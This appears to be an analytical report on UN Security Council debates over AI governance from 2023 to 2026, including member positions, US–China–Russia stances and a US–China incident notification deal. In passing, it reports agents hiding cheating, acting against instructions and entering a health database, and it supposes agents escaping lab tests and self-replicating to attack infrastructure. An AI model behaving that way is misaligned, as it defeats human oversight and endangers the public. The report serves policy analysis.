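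In 2023 France cited large disinformation campaigns in the Central African Republic and Mali, and others accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine, but it did not show what part AI had played in them. By 2025 the Council had heard better evidence about AI's abilities from Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts. He told members that AI was improving fast at helping people design persuasion and disinformation campaigns. None of these speakers showed that AI-made falsehoods had started or prolonged a war.

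Members also disagree about who spreads disinformation. Russia told the Council in 2023 that Western social networks and intelligence services used algorithms to spread falsehoods and block unwelcome truths. At the same meeting, the United States said that no state should use AI to censor or repress people. A government can call a filter protection against lies or censorship, depending on whose messages the filter blocks, so a Council text against AI disinformation would probably have to leave the word "disinformation" vague.

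### Biological and chemical weapons

In 2023 Brazil's ambassador expressed alarm at news reports that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens. In 2025 David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that diplomats, peacebuilders and terrorists now carried superhuman expertise on their phones, and he warned of novel chemical and biological weapons within easy reach of hostile actors.

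Brazil's news reports were the only evidence either of them offered, and they concerned design, which is only the first step towards a usable weapon. No Council member described an attempt to use AI for such a weapon at the formal meetings on AI from 2023 to 2025.

The lack of cases is less reassuring for dangerous pathogens than it would be for disinformation. Governments can learn from many small cases of false stories and adjust their response, but a single release of a dangerous pathogen could kill a great many people before anyone could learn from it.

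### Mozambique's condition for a treaty

Mozambique went further than any other member on loss of control in 2023. Its deputy foreign minister, Gonçalves, spoke of concerns that AI was advancing so fast that it might "no longer be safely controllable", and said some models already had abilities that their creators could not understand or control. He recalled the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who uses magic to set a broom to work and cannot make it stop. He said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use.

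Even a government that doubted the danger could accept the proposal, because it would have no obligations until the evidence emerged. But Gonçalves did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and he gave the Council no specific role in the negotiations. The General Assembly's Scientific Panel, which did not exist in 2023, could now judge the evidence.

The timing is harder to fix. Governments have spent years discussing autonomous weapons in a UN expert group without starting treaty negotiations. By the time the evidence was strong enough to persuade all of them that AI could end humanity, there might be very little time left to act.

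The accidents of 2026 probably do not meet Mozambique's condition. They are credible evidence that AI agents can act against their instructions, and Stanciuc reports that Bengio told the Council some agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. But this behavior is far less serious than a threat to human existence. The accidents do make a good case for starting talks on monitoring, the less ambitious half of what Mozambique wanted.

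Mozambique itself did not repeat the idea at Blinken's meeting in December 2024, days before its term ended. It asked instead for binding standards on AI in armed conflict.

### Who warned about loss of control

The table counts a Council member only if it warned that AI in general, not just a weapon, could escape human control or endanger humanity without anyone intending it.

| Meeting | Members | What they said |
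|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 3 of 15 | China wanted to stop AI from running away "like a wild horse"; Ecuador asked how to ensure that its discoveries would "serve us rather than destroy us"; Mozambique feared it might no longer be controllable |
| December 2024 | 1 of 15 | South Korea warned of "AI being out of human control" |
| September 2025 | 2 of 15 | South Korea feared that AI might "escape human control"; Russia said that a race to develop an "uncontrolled technology" could pose an existential risk |
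| September 2026 | At least 2 | France compared AI to a runaway computer; Britain wanted governments to get better at preventing AI accidents |

Slovenia is a doubtful case because it called AI an existential threat in 2024 and 2025 without explaining how. Including it would raise the count to two for 2024 and three for 2025. The count also leaves out members that only wanted AI to stay under human control, as Japan did in 2023 and China in 2024 and 2025. The figure for 2026 is a minimum because press reports quote only some of the speakers.

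These numbers depend partly on who was on the Council and partly on what the convening state wanted to discuss, so they do not show steadily growing alarm. None of the main questions in Blinken's concept note mentioned loss of control, whereas France called the 2026 meeting because of the summer's accidents.

Members' language changed more than the numbers did. In 2023 they relied on metaphors and history. Ecuador, for example, recalled that Einstein and Oppenheimer had faced a similar question about their own discoveries. South Korea's ambassador spoke more plainly in 2024.

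In 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, compared AI to a cute tiger cub that might grow up to devour its owners, an image he borrowed from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. He also said that if AI escaped human control, disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks would follow. These are mostly forms of misuse, so he may partly have meant that governments would lose control over who used the technology.

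By September 2026 speakers had real incidents to discuss, but they still used metaphors. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, brought up HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Ed Miliband, his British counterpart, spoke more practically about transparency from AI companies and preventing accidents, according to 尚 and 谭.

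### Culprits and accidents

The Council is better equipped to deal with misuse than with loss of control because someone is responsible for misuse. It can freeze a terrorist group's money and ban its leaders from travelling. In 2025, Liechtenstein reminded members that the Council can also refer situations involving the gravest crimes to the International Criminal Court, but added that governments had not settled how the law applies to cyber warfare. Guyana said that parties under Council sanctions were using AI to evade those sanctions, but it gave no example.

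Members can disagree even when there is a culprit to blame. They reportedly argued over which groups to mention even in their statement on terrorism. Agreement is easiest when the culprit is a group that no permanent member supports. Some of the accusations about hacking and disinformation are against permanent members or their allies, and a permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or an ally.

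Loss of control may involve no hostile party. Bengio told the Council in 2026 that it faced a threat none of its members would choose, Reuters reports. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test in California, copies itself to computers abroad and shuts down hospital networks in three countries, without anyone ordering the attack. The Council could not deter the agent by freezing its assets, and sanctions on the company would come after the harm was done. The United States could also veto the sanctions, and it would have an obvious interest in protecting a leading American company. China could do the same for a company in Shanghai.

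Prevention therefore matters more than punishment. Before anything went wrong, governments would have to require tests, monitoring and reliable ways to shut systems down, and these duties would fall most heavily on American and Chinese companies. That makes agreement difficult, but loss of control is politically easier than misuse in one respect. A permanent member may want to protect an ally that spreads disinformation, but it has no reason to protect an escaped agent, even if it wants to protect the agent's developer. Members might agree more easily to warn one another and help in an emergency than to set rules for developers.

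Misuse and loss of control may be hard to tell apart in practice. Someone might release an agent deliberately and then lose control of it, or a government might order an attack and then call it an accident. The ability to pause an AI system, which China asked for in 2023, would be useful in either case.

### Is the danger speculative?

The United States rejected the concern most openly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council that "so-called existential risk" was one of the ideological fixations endangering progress. He argued that broad over-regulation would concentrate power and increase the risk that people would use AI for tyranny.

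A year later, after the accidents, he said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, according to Borenstein and Peltz. This is a stronger argument because a government can accept that AI might escape control and still think that a global body would handle the problem badly.

In 2023, Russia doubted that anyone knew enough to link AI with threats to peace. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said he had asked an AI system whether AI was such a threat, and he read out the answer. It listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, and added that AI could also have a positive impact. Polyanskiy concluded that the link was "somewhat artificial" and that AI agreed with him, although the answer had listed several threats. His better argument was that the unknowns still far outnumbered the knowns, and that a proper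 scientific assessment would probably take years. That was reasonable at the time, before the Scientific Panel existed and before any of the accidents.

Albania called people who warned of risks to civilisation "more alarmist", but accepted that AI's speed raised serious questions. Slovenia argued for attention to present harms, but did not deny the larger danger. In 2024 its representative said AI's risks were "not speculative or distant", citing the reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza.

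The Council's record gives little support to the fear, common among people who make this case, that talk of extinction will draw attention away from people AI is already harming. There was one clear warning about loss of control in 2024 and two in 2025, which left members plenty of time to discuss weapons, disinformation and unequal access to technology. The 2026 briefing put loss of control first, but terrorism and peacemaking had their own meetings that month.

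The accidents have also made it less accurate to call the risk of losing control "speculative", although sceptics can still fairly say that the evidence for a permanent loss of control is incomplete.

A member may accept the danger and still not want the Council to deal with it. Russia's representative said that an AI race could pose an existential risk, but also said in the same speech that it was difficult to understand how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate.

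## Where do the United States, China and Russia stand?

Russia has doubted since the Council's first meeting on AI that the subject belongs on its agenda. The United States reversed its position in nine months, and since 2025 it has opposed international control more firmly than Russia has. China has consistently supported a central role for the UN but has said little about what the Council itself should do.

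The table gives each country's main position at the four formal meetings on AI. The 2023 wording comes from the UN Security Council record, and the 2024 and 2025 wording comes from separate United Nations transcripts. For 2026, the Center on International Cooperation quotes the American speech, and 尚 and 谭 summarise the Chinese and Russian ones.

| Meeting | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
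| July 2023 | Welcomed talks on "when and how to take action" against misuse | The Council "could conduct in-depth studies" of AI in conflicts | The choice of the Council was "not obvious to us" |
| December 2024 | The Council should help "set, update and eventually enforce" norms | The UN should become "the main channel" for governing AI | The Council is not "the appropriate format" for AI as a separate subject |
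| September 2025 | "We totally reject" centralised control by international bodies | The Council's role is "indispensable" | Discussion in the Council faces "clear limitations" |
| September 2026 | Dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" | Development and security should count equally | Each state should set its own controls |

Russia objects to the Security Council's involvement in AI, China to rules made by a few rich countries, and the United States to any international body with power over AI.

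### How the American position changed

DeLaurentis, who spoke for the United States in July 2023, treated AI as a fairly familiar problem. He said the Council already had experience with "dual-use" capabilities, which have both civilian and military uses. It could therefore discuss how to respond if governments or other groups misused AI to undermine peace. He did not propose that it discuss AI systems that go wrong by themselves. At home, the Biden administration relied largely on voluntary measures, and the AI framework he described to the Council was a set of guidelines that companies did not have to follow.

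In December 2024, Antony Blinken reported that American companies had promised to develop watermarks for AI-generated content and to protect their models better from hackers. The United States had launched an international network of AI safety institutes to develop shared tests. It had also joined the European Union and nine other countries in signing what Blinken called the first international treaty on AI, which commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI. He argued that the United States, as home to the world's leading technology companies, had a responsibility to influence how AI developed. His call for the Council to help enforce norms went well beyond these measures, since most of them were voluntary and the treaty leaves out national defence.

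Donald Trump became president a month later. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The UN's machine transcript continues with "in global governance of AI", while press reports have "and global governance". If he said "in", he might have been objecting only to centralised global governance. In his next speech to the Council, in September 2026, he made clear that his objection was broader, warning against any drift towards global governance "in this forum and in others".

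Kratsios wanted governments to make agreements with one another, without an international body above them. In 2025 he praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and said that "dealmaking and diplomacy" could spread the benefits of AI.

Other American officials have said much the same outside the Council. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global governance framework at a summit in Washington in June 2026, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country should aim to contribute to future breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies, rather than try to build every part of its technology supply chain at home. Countries that took this advice would presumably keep buying much of their AI from American companies.

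The day before the Council met in September 2026, Trump said the United States would reject efforts to control AI as it tried to win the development race with China, Borenstein and Peltz report. Gold (2026) points out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

Some parts of American policy stayed the same after the change of administration. Neither administration gave the Council a draft text on AI. Both warned that governments would use AI to control their own people. DeLaurentis spoke of censorship and repression, Blinken of the surveillance of journalists and dissidents, and Kratsios of "political control and social engineering". Both administrations also offered to share American technology, Blinken through training, local data sets and tools for researchers, and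 Kratsios through exports.

### Commerce, rivalry and distrust of international bodies

A common explanation for the American position is that the United States leads in AI and does not want other countries to slow its companies down. Much of what Kratsios said and did in 2025 supports this explanation. He wanted American AI to become "a global gold standard" and promoted a government programme to export complete packages of AI technology. The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI* took his speech to mean that the United States would always lead the world in AI.

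The US commercial lead cannot explain the reversal, however, because American companies also led in 2023 and 2024. A leading country can either try to write international rules that suit its companies or refuse to have any. The Biden administration leaned towards the first policy, and the Trump administration chose the second.

The companies' testimony in 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the commercial explanation. Borenstein and Peltz report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both wanted countries to set safeguards through the Security Council. Kratsios opposed new global structures at the same meeting. He may have been thinking of other American businesses, such as chipmakers and smaller developers, but he was not simply repeating what two of the country's best-known AI companies had asked for.

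Rivalry with China is part of the explanation, as Trump openly said, though that rivalry also existed under Biden. A government that thinks it is ahead in AI has little reason to accept limits, particularly if it doubts that its rival would obey them.

A general distrust of international bodies probably explains the change best. In 2025, Kratsios listed "social equity" and "climate catastrophism" alongside existential risk as fixations that endanger progress. The first two have little to do with selling AI or beating China, but Trump's supporters associate them with the UN. The commercial lead and the race with China make it easier for the administration to act on this distrust, because the United States needs other countries' help to develop AI less than they need its technology.

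### What China wants from the UN, and from the Council

China's statements have been more consistent. In 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN and wanted every country to take part in writing principles for AI. His successor, Fu Cong, called the UN the main channel for governing AI in 2024, and vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu repeated in 2025 that the UN should play a central role.

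In the best-known phrase from these speeches, Zhang demanded that humankind have "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". He meant the ability to stop an AI system, and did not mention a general halt to AI research. Kratsios argued against such a halt in 2026, which did not really address Zhang's demand. China has shown little interest in a halt either. Fu told the Council in 2024 that nobody should stop eating for fear of choking, and wanted governments to encourage innovation while controlling the risks.

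China has been less clear about the Council's role. Zhang suggested that the Council study how AI affects conflicts and add to the tools the UN uses for peace. Fu mentioned no task for it in 2024. In 2025, Ma called its role indispensable for "advancing global AI governance" and managing newer kinds of security risk. But he proposed only that it explore uses of AI in peacekeeping and peacebuilding, and promote a joint response to misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminals. He looked to the UN as a whole for the broader rules, and welcomed the General Assembly's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue.

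In September 2026, Fu again called for solidarity and said that AI should benefit humanity. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) sums up China's position as a call for shared global governance. 尚 and 谭's one-sentence summary of Fu's speech mentions no specific role for the Council. He may have proposed one that the summary left out, but a speech about the UN in general would match what he said in 2024.

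Unlike the United States, China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But oversight can mean anything from a yearly discussion to inspectors in a data centre, and China's speeches from 2023 to 2025 suggest it favours the weaker kind. Zhang wanted each country to govern AI in line with its own conditions, and Ma wanted standards "based on broad consensus". If inspections needed consensus, a UN body could not inspect a Chinese developer without China's agreement. China has so far given up very little by supporting global governance, and because the United States opposes it, China has not had to say how much oversight it would accept.

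### Access for developing countries, and for China

Observers often say that China talks about AI governance to win over developing countries, and there is good evidence for this. China sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on building AI skills, which passed by consensus, and set up a group of states to promote the subject. In 2025 Ma promised developing countries 200 training and support programmes on AI and the digital economy. The effort seems to have earned goodwill. Pakistan's defence minister told the Council that the resolution was a "landmark achievement".

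Russia, like China, appeals to developing countries. In 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, pointed out that 89 percent of people in Europe had internet access, compared with 25 percent in low-income countries. A year later Russia offered technical help to the "global south and east". Many developing countries lack computers and trained staff, and China's 200 programmes could help some of them, whatever China hopes to gain.

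China also wants access to technology for itself. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony, forming exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing the progress of others. Ma objected to "high fences around a small yard", a play on the phrase American officials had used for their restrictions on sensitive technology. China was a main target of those restrictions and had lost access to the most advanced American chips in 2022. Countries without the money or electricity for a large data centre had less to lose from the restrictions, so China's complaint about them overlaps less with its complaint about poor countries' lack of technology than its speeches suggest.

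When China attacks exclusive clubs, it seems to object mainly to those that shut it out or try to hold back its technology. It took part in Britain's Bletchley summit in 2023 and supported its declaration, so it will join a Western-led group that admits it. It also works in groups of its own. Fu told the Council about an AI study group within BRICS, an association of large emerging economies that includes Russia but not the United States.

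### Russia's arguments against the Council

In 2023 Polyanskiy argued that too little was known to link AI with threats to peace. He also thought it would be "counterproductive" for the Council to duplicate the work of specialised forums that were already discussing autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. He opposed any "supranational" body to oversee AI, meaning one with authority over states, and said that no country should impose its rules outside its borders. In his view, agreement had to come from dialogue among sovereign states as equals.

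This is close to what Kratsios said two years later. Both speakers appealed to sovereignty and rejected an authority above the state. The two countries differ over the role of the rest of the UN. In 2025 the Russian representative asked the Council not to mistake Russia's view of the Council for its view of the UN as a whole. Russia wanted the UN to coordinate work on AI, and it welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

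Polyanskiy wanted governments to take over the lead from companies, which he said had developed digital technology faster than states could regulate it. As an example of Russia's contribution, he described a national code of ethics for AI, but Russian technology companies had developed the code and it was not legally binding. His government apparently worried more about foreign rules than about a lack of rules at home.

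In December 2024 Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, said it would be wrong to limit a global issue to the Council's fifteen members. He objected to discussing AI "as an individual subject", which left room for the Council to discuss it in connection with, for example, a peacekeeping mission. He also cited history to argue against American leadership. He said the United States had helped create the world trading system but blocked the work of the World Trade Organization once its own dominance began to fade, and had promoted action on climate change but then expanded its oil and gas exports. He expected the United States to do the same with AI.

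Nebenzia also had a recent grievance, because the United States had blacklisted four Russian technology companies eight days before the meeting. One was NtechLab, which makes facial recognition software. He presented the blacklisting as a way to get rid of competitors, but the United States may have had other reasons, since police and armies can also use facial recognition. Even so, the blacklisting might make Russian officials somewhat sceptical of American talk of open markets. It came nine months after the General Assembly adopted an American resolution that referred to a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".

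At the 2026 meeting, the Russian deputy ambassador wanted dialogue on AI to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭. An intergovernmental process would keep decisions away from people like the three company heads who had just addressed the Council. A consensus rule would let any government block an agreement. Global Issues reports that two months later in Geneva, under the same rule, about 100 countries failed to get negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

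### Would the West write the rules?

Russia expressed its fear of Western rules most explicitly in September 2025, when its representative complained of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" in the Council. He warned that these states might use their position to preserve their technological lead.

The Council's membership and its record of meetings on AI partly support Nebenzia's argument. The United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia held six of the fifteen seats that month, though they have a much smaller share of the world's population. South Korea, an American ally, held a seventh. Western countries and South Korea also convened all four formal meetings on AI, and so chose the questions and the expert speakers. Nebenzia named the United States, Western Europe, Japan and South Korea as the undisputed leaders in AI investment, and China and India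 as leaders in the global south. He did not put Russia in either group, and a country that is behind in AI has good reason to worry about rules written by those ahead of it.

But the West cannot impose binding rules on Russia through the Council, because its seven votes fall short of the nine needed and Russia has a veto. If Russia only wanted to avoid such rules, the Council would be one of the safest UN bodies for it.

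A larger forum does not necessarily protect Russia from Western ideas either. Russia condemned the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, saying it left out most developing countries. A few weeks later, the summit's organisers, South Korea and the Netherlands, took a resolution on the same subject to a committee of the General Assembly. South Korea told the Council that 165 countries supported the resolution.

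Russia's preferences make more sense as an effort to avoid obligations it has not accepted. It likes the Geneva group, where it can block a decision, and the Assembly's Panel and Dialogue, which cannot bind it. The Council can bind states, and although Russia has a veto there, using it against a popular draft would damage it politically. Keeping AI out of the Council spares Russia from having to choose between vetoing such a draft and being bound by it. Russia's fear of Western rules is probably sincere, but it would presumably resist binding rules from anyone else too.

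### Britain and France

The three Western permanent members no longer agree, which weakens Russia's portrayal of the West as united. Britain has moved towards regulation while the United States has moved away from it. In December 2024, Kariuki's *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* focused mainly on benefits, such as earlier warning of conflicts and better planning for emergencies. In 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI and building it safely into society. A year later Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that people would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place.

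France has been the steadiest supporter of work within the UN. It called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" in 2023, and said in 2025 that the Council had a specific role in preventing conflict, keeping peace and rebuilding after war. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia's last day as a Council member, France joined Denmark and Greece in supporting a statement on AI and peace that Slovenia had initiated. No other permanent member took part. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that the statement recognises AI's potential and the significant risks of irresponsible use. France had also argued that AI spreads dangerous expertise. When it convened the 2026 meeting, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that countries must regulate AI as they had once regulated the atom.

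### The US-China arrangement on AI incidents

Xi was on his way to Washington for a state visit when Kratsios warned the Council about global governance. Borenstein and Peltz report that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said beforehand that the two countries had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Two weeks after the Council meeting, the Center on International Cooperation described the result as a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

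Such a notification mechanism is meant to stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory during a test and enters a Chinese electricity company's computers. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States and suspect American intelligence. Under the mechanism, the American government would tell the Chinese government which system was responsible, when the intrusion began and whether the laboratory had stopped it. The Chinese government could compare this with its own records before deciding how to respond.

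For this to work, the laboratory must notice the escape and report it to its own government, which must then judge it serious enough to pass on. Someone in Beijing must also be available to receive the message and willing to believe it. Belief is the hardest condition to meet, and the agent's traces would help only if the laboratory was willing to share them.

Rivals have made similar agreements before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. The agreement required only a shared wish not to start a war by mistake, not general trust or agreement on how many weapons each side should have. The United States and China have the same interest in avoiding AI accidents, even though each wants to win the race to develop AI.

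The deal is consistent with what Kratsios told the Council, since it is an agreement between two governments and creates no international body above them. It also continues talks that began before the change of American president. Xi and Joe Biden discussed AI in Lima in November 2024 and, by China's account, agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve their security.

The arrangement is slightly more awkward for China, because Fu had told the Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and this arrangement includes only two. China can fairly reply that a promise to exchange warnings makes no rules for anyone else. That defence would be much weaker if the two governments later agreed on which systems were too dangerous to build.

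Working outside the Council has practical advantages for the United States and China. They need no other country's vote, and Russia cannot veto the result. They can keep sensitive information between themselves, which would be difficult with all fifteen Council members involved. Since many of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, an agreement between the two countries could also cover a large share of the systems most likely to cause a serious incident.

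A deal between Washington and Beijing gives other countries no right to a warning. Australia, whose health database an OpenAI agent had entered, is an American ally and might well get one anyway in such a case, but a country on worse terms with both governments would have less reason to expect it. The arrangement could also lapse if relations between the two governments soured, which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

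The Center on International Cooperation thinks such separate efforts might eventually come together in the UN's newer processes, which are open to every country. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been shut out.

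## Why has the Council adopted no text on AI itself?

The Council adopted no resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI between July 2023, when it first met formally on the subject, and the beginning of December 2026. Security Council Report reviewed the Council's work on technology up to March 2026 and found only one text devoted to technology itself, a presidential statement about science in general. The September 2026 briefing on frontier AI ended without a text on AI, and accounts of the November debate mention none. The NYU Center on International Cooperation wrote in September that the Council had "issued statements" on AI, but did not name them. It probably meant the statement on science.

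The Council has had plenty of opportunities to adopt a text. Security Council Report lists 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025. Fourteen were informal, so the Council could not adopt anything at them, but nine were formal. Two of the formal meetings produced presidential statements, one on technology in peacekeeping in August 2021 and the one on science in October 2024.

### Texts that come close

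Security Council Report has also collected passages on technology from fourteen resolutions and two presidential statements. None of these passages contains the words "artificial intelligence". The collection is preliminary, so some other text may mention AI in passing. These are the passages that come closest to the subject:

| Text | Subject | Words on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2098, 2013 | Peacekeeping in Congo | "surveillance capabilities provided by unmanned aerial systems" |
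| Resolution 2341, 2017 | Terrorist attacks on infrastructure | "cybersecurity", in a list of protective measures |
| Presidential statement, August 2021 | Peacekeeping | "existing and new technologies, especially digital technology" |
| Resolution 2617, 2021 | Counter-terrorism | "other emerging technologies" |
| Resolution 2663, 2022 | Keeping weapons of mass destruction from armed groups | "rapid advances in science, technology and international commerce" |
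| Resolution 2686, 2023 | Hate speech and extremism | "including through social media platforms" |
| Resolution 2734, 2024 | Sanctions on terrorists | "other new and emerging technologies" |
| Presidential statement, October 2024 | Science | "scientific advances" |

Some of this language covers AI without naming it. A terrorist recruiter who has a chatbot write his messages is using what Resolution 2734 calls a "new and emerging" technology. But in that passage the Council only expresses concern, which obliges nobody to act.

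The mandates of peace operations come no closer to addressing AI. In 2024 the Council called on all parties in South Sudan to refrain from "misinformation and disinformation campaigns" against the UN mission there. A year later, the matching passage referred to "false and falsified information" instead. Neither version distinguishes AI-generated lies from those written by people.

The September 2026 presidential statement on terrorism may be an exception. The preview that Global Issues reprinted quotes none of the statement's disputed "new tech language", but the statement may well name AI, since the briefers were due to discuss militants' use of it. Even so, it would be a text about terrorism that covers AI as one of the tools terrorists use.

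### What members cut in October 2024

In the Swiss statement on science, members pledged to "take into account scientific advances more systematically", but only "where appropriate" and "in line with its mandate", and only for the effects of science on peace and security. They also recognised that technology may advance faster when fields of science converge, bringing both promise and risk, a description that fits gene editing as well as AI.

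According to Security Council Report, earlier drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular crises. They also referred to expert advice, partnerships with scientists, and the use of science in peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention. Members took all of this out. One member, which Security Council Report does not name, asked for the reference to peace operations to be removed. Russia had an obvious motive, since it argued at the adoption meeting that the Council "should not encroach" on the work of the General Assembly's peacekeeping committee.

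Members also deleted a promise in the draft to "anticipate" the effects of science, leaving a promise to take them into account. The Council can take the effects of drones or AI into account after somebody has used them in a war, but to anticipate those effects it would have to look for risks beforehand, and it would need people with the expertise to identify them.

### The joint statement of December 2025

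Fourteen months later, four Council members used the verb again. In Slovenia's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (31 December 2025), Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece urged Council members and others to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks".

According to the Stimson Center, the four recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and committed themselves to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". A UN body is "seized" of a matter while it keeps it under consideration, and Council resolutions usually end with a decision to remain seized. The four could not make that decision for the Council, so their use of the phrase promised only their own attention. They also described AI as an "enabler" of cyber and information threats, and insisted that its use comply with international law, including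 humanitarian and human rights law.

They took no position on who should govern AI. The Stimson Center sees this as an advantage because interested members can monitor AI's effects on security without first settling which UN body is in charge.

A joint statement needs only the agreement of the governments that sign it. Eleven Council members did not sign this one, including Britain and South Korea, which had both convened formal meetings on AI. It is not public whether they refused or Slovenia never asked them. The group's influence inside the Council will be brief, because Slovenia has already left and the terms of Denmark and Greece end on 31 December 2026, leaving France as the only one of the four with a seat.

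### Was there ever a draft on AI?

There is no public trace of a draft resolution or presidential statement on AI. Members negotiate in private, so one may have existed, but failed drafts usually become known. After a debate on cybersecurity in June 2021, Estonia prepared a presidential statement and approached the other members one by one. They broadly supported its aims but disagreed over how international law applies in cyberspace, and some worried about interfering with talks in the General Assembly. Estonia gave up. Security Council Report described that draft in some detail, as well as the lines cut from the Swiss one. It reports nothing similar for AI, and mentions a Council text on AI only as something members might attempt in future.

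The simplest explanation for the missing text is that no government wrote one. On many subjects a particular member, known as the penholder, regularly drafts the Council's texts. AI has no penholder, no agenda item of its own and no regular report for members to respond to. Britain, the United States, South Korea and France each organised a formal meeting on AI, then handed the presidency to a country with other priorities.

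Slovenia came closest to taking the lead. In December 2024, it asked for more briefings on AI. It later said it was "ready to consider concrete actions by the Council", such as recognising that AI in weapons must comply with international law. It also suggested a model for the whole Council, so it was almost certainly the unnamed member that proposed periodic reviews of technology at the Arria-formula meeting of April 2025.

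A government can be ready to consider an action without being close to drafting a text. Slovenia may have concluded that the Council would not agree on a presidential statement, or it may have run out of time. In either case, the lack of a sponsor only partly explains why the Council has adopted no text, because governments seldom spend months on a text they expect others to block.

### Opposition from permanent members

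The NYU Center on International Cooperation believes the permanent members lack the consensus needed for a new Council body or agenda item on AI. The obstacle to an agenda item is only political, because the veto doesn't apply to it, but a presidential statement needs the agreement of every Council member.

There is direct evidence that some permanent members dislike the idea of a Council role in AI, but none that they have blocked a text. Until the end of 2024, Russia was the only permanent member that clearly objected to AI as a subject for the Council. Although Russia had vetoed a draft on climate and security in 2021, a sponsor might have hoped that it would abstain on a mild resolution on AI, but nobody tried to pass one. The United States has since rejected international control of AI, so a sponsor would now have to win over two permanent members.

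How strongly the permanent members resist a text probably depends on its subject. All fifteen Council members had to agree to the September 2026 statement on terrorism, including any language on technology that remained after the talks. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed a draft that would have imposed new sanctions on North Korea, but according to Security Council Report, its passage on North Korean hacking had strong support among members. These cases suggest that the permanent members can accept language on technology when it concerns a threat they already recognise. The United States would find a text on how to govern AI much harder to accept, and Russia would find it hard to accept one that gave the Council a new role.

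Opposition from permanent members is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a text since January 2025. It is a weaker explanation for the eighteen months before that, when a sponsor would have had American, British and French goodwill.

### The General Assembly as the proper forum

Several governments have said that the Council should leave this work to others. In the Council's 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt said that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body" on matters that require the participation of every state. According to Security Council Report, Russia and some other members still took a similar view of AI in August 2025.

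Estonia's experience shows that this view can help stop a text. But the view fits cybersecurity better than AI. Cybersecurity has been on the Assembly's agenda since 1998, and governments have negotiated over it since 2004. AI has no comparable history of talks about peace and security, so the Council has less to pre-empt.

The Assembly's newer institutions, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, deal only with non-military AI. By the end of 2024, the Assembly had also adopted a resolution on military AI that asked the Secretary-General for a report. The Geneva group covers only autonomous weapons. The case for leaving AI to the Assembly is therefore weaker for the military uses closest to the Council's own work than for civilian uses.

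The disagreements persist when a subject moves to the General Assembly. Before world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, negotiators deleted a section on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI. They kept a shorter commitment to continue assessing the risks of military AI.

The Council could also speak on AI even if its members prefer to discuss the subject in the Assembly. In the statement on science, members took note of the Assembly's work and added their own commitment, and they could do the same in a statement on AI.

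### Brazil's case against securitising AI

Brazil made a broader objection in July 2023, warning the Council not to "overly securitize the topic by concentrating discussions in this Chamber". To securitise a subject is to treat it mainly as a threat, which tends to put security officials in charge of it and to justify unusual measures.

According to the UN Security Council record, Brazil's ambassador, França Danese, said that AI, unlike other inventions with possible consequences for security, had developed mostly for civilian purposes. He said its largest effects on society would probably come from peaceful uses, so it was premature to see it mainly as a matter of peace and security. Because AI touches every part of life, understanding it required a wide range of views, and he thought the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was best suited to a structured, long-term discussion.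 He gave the example of the Assembly's working group on cybersecurity, which was open to all and had made progress despite poor relations between the major powers.

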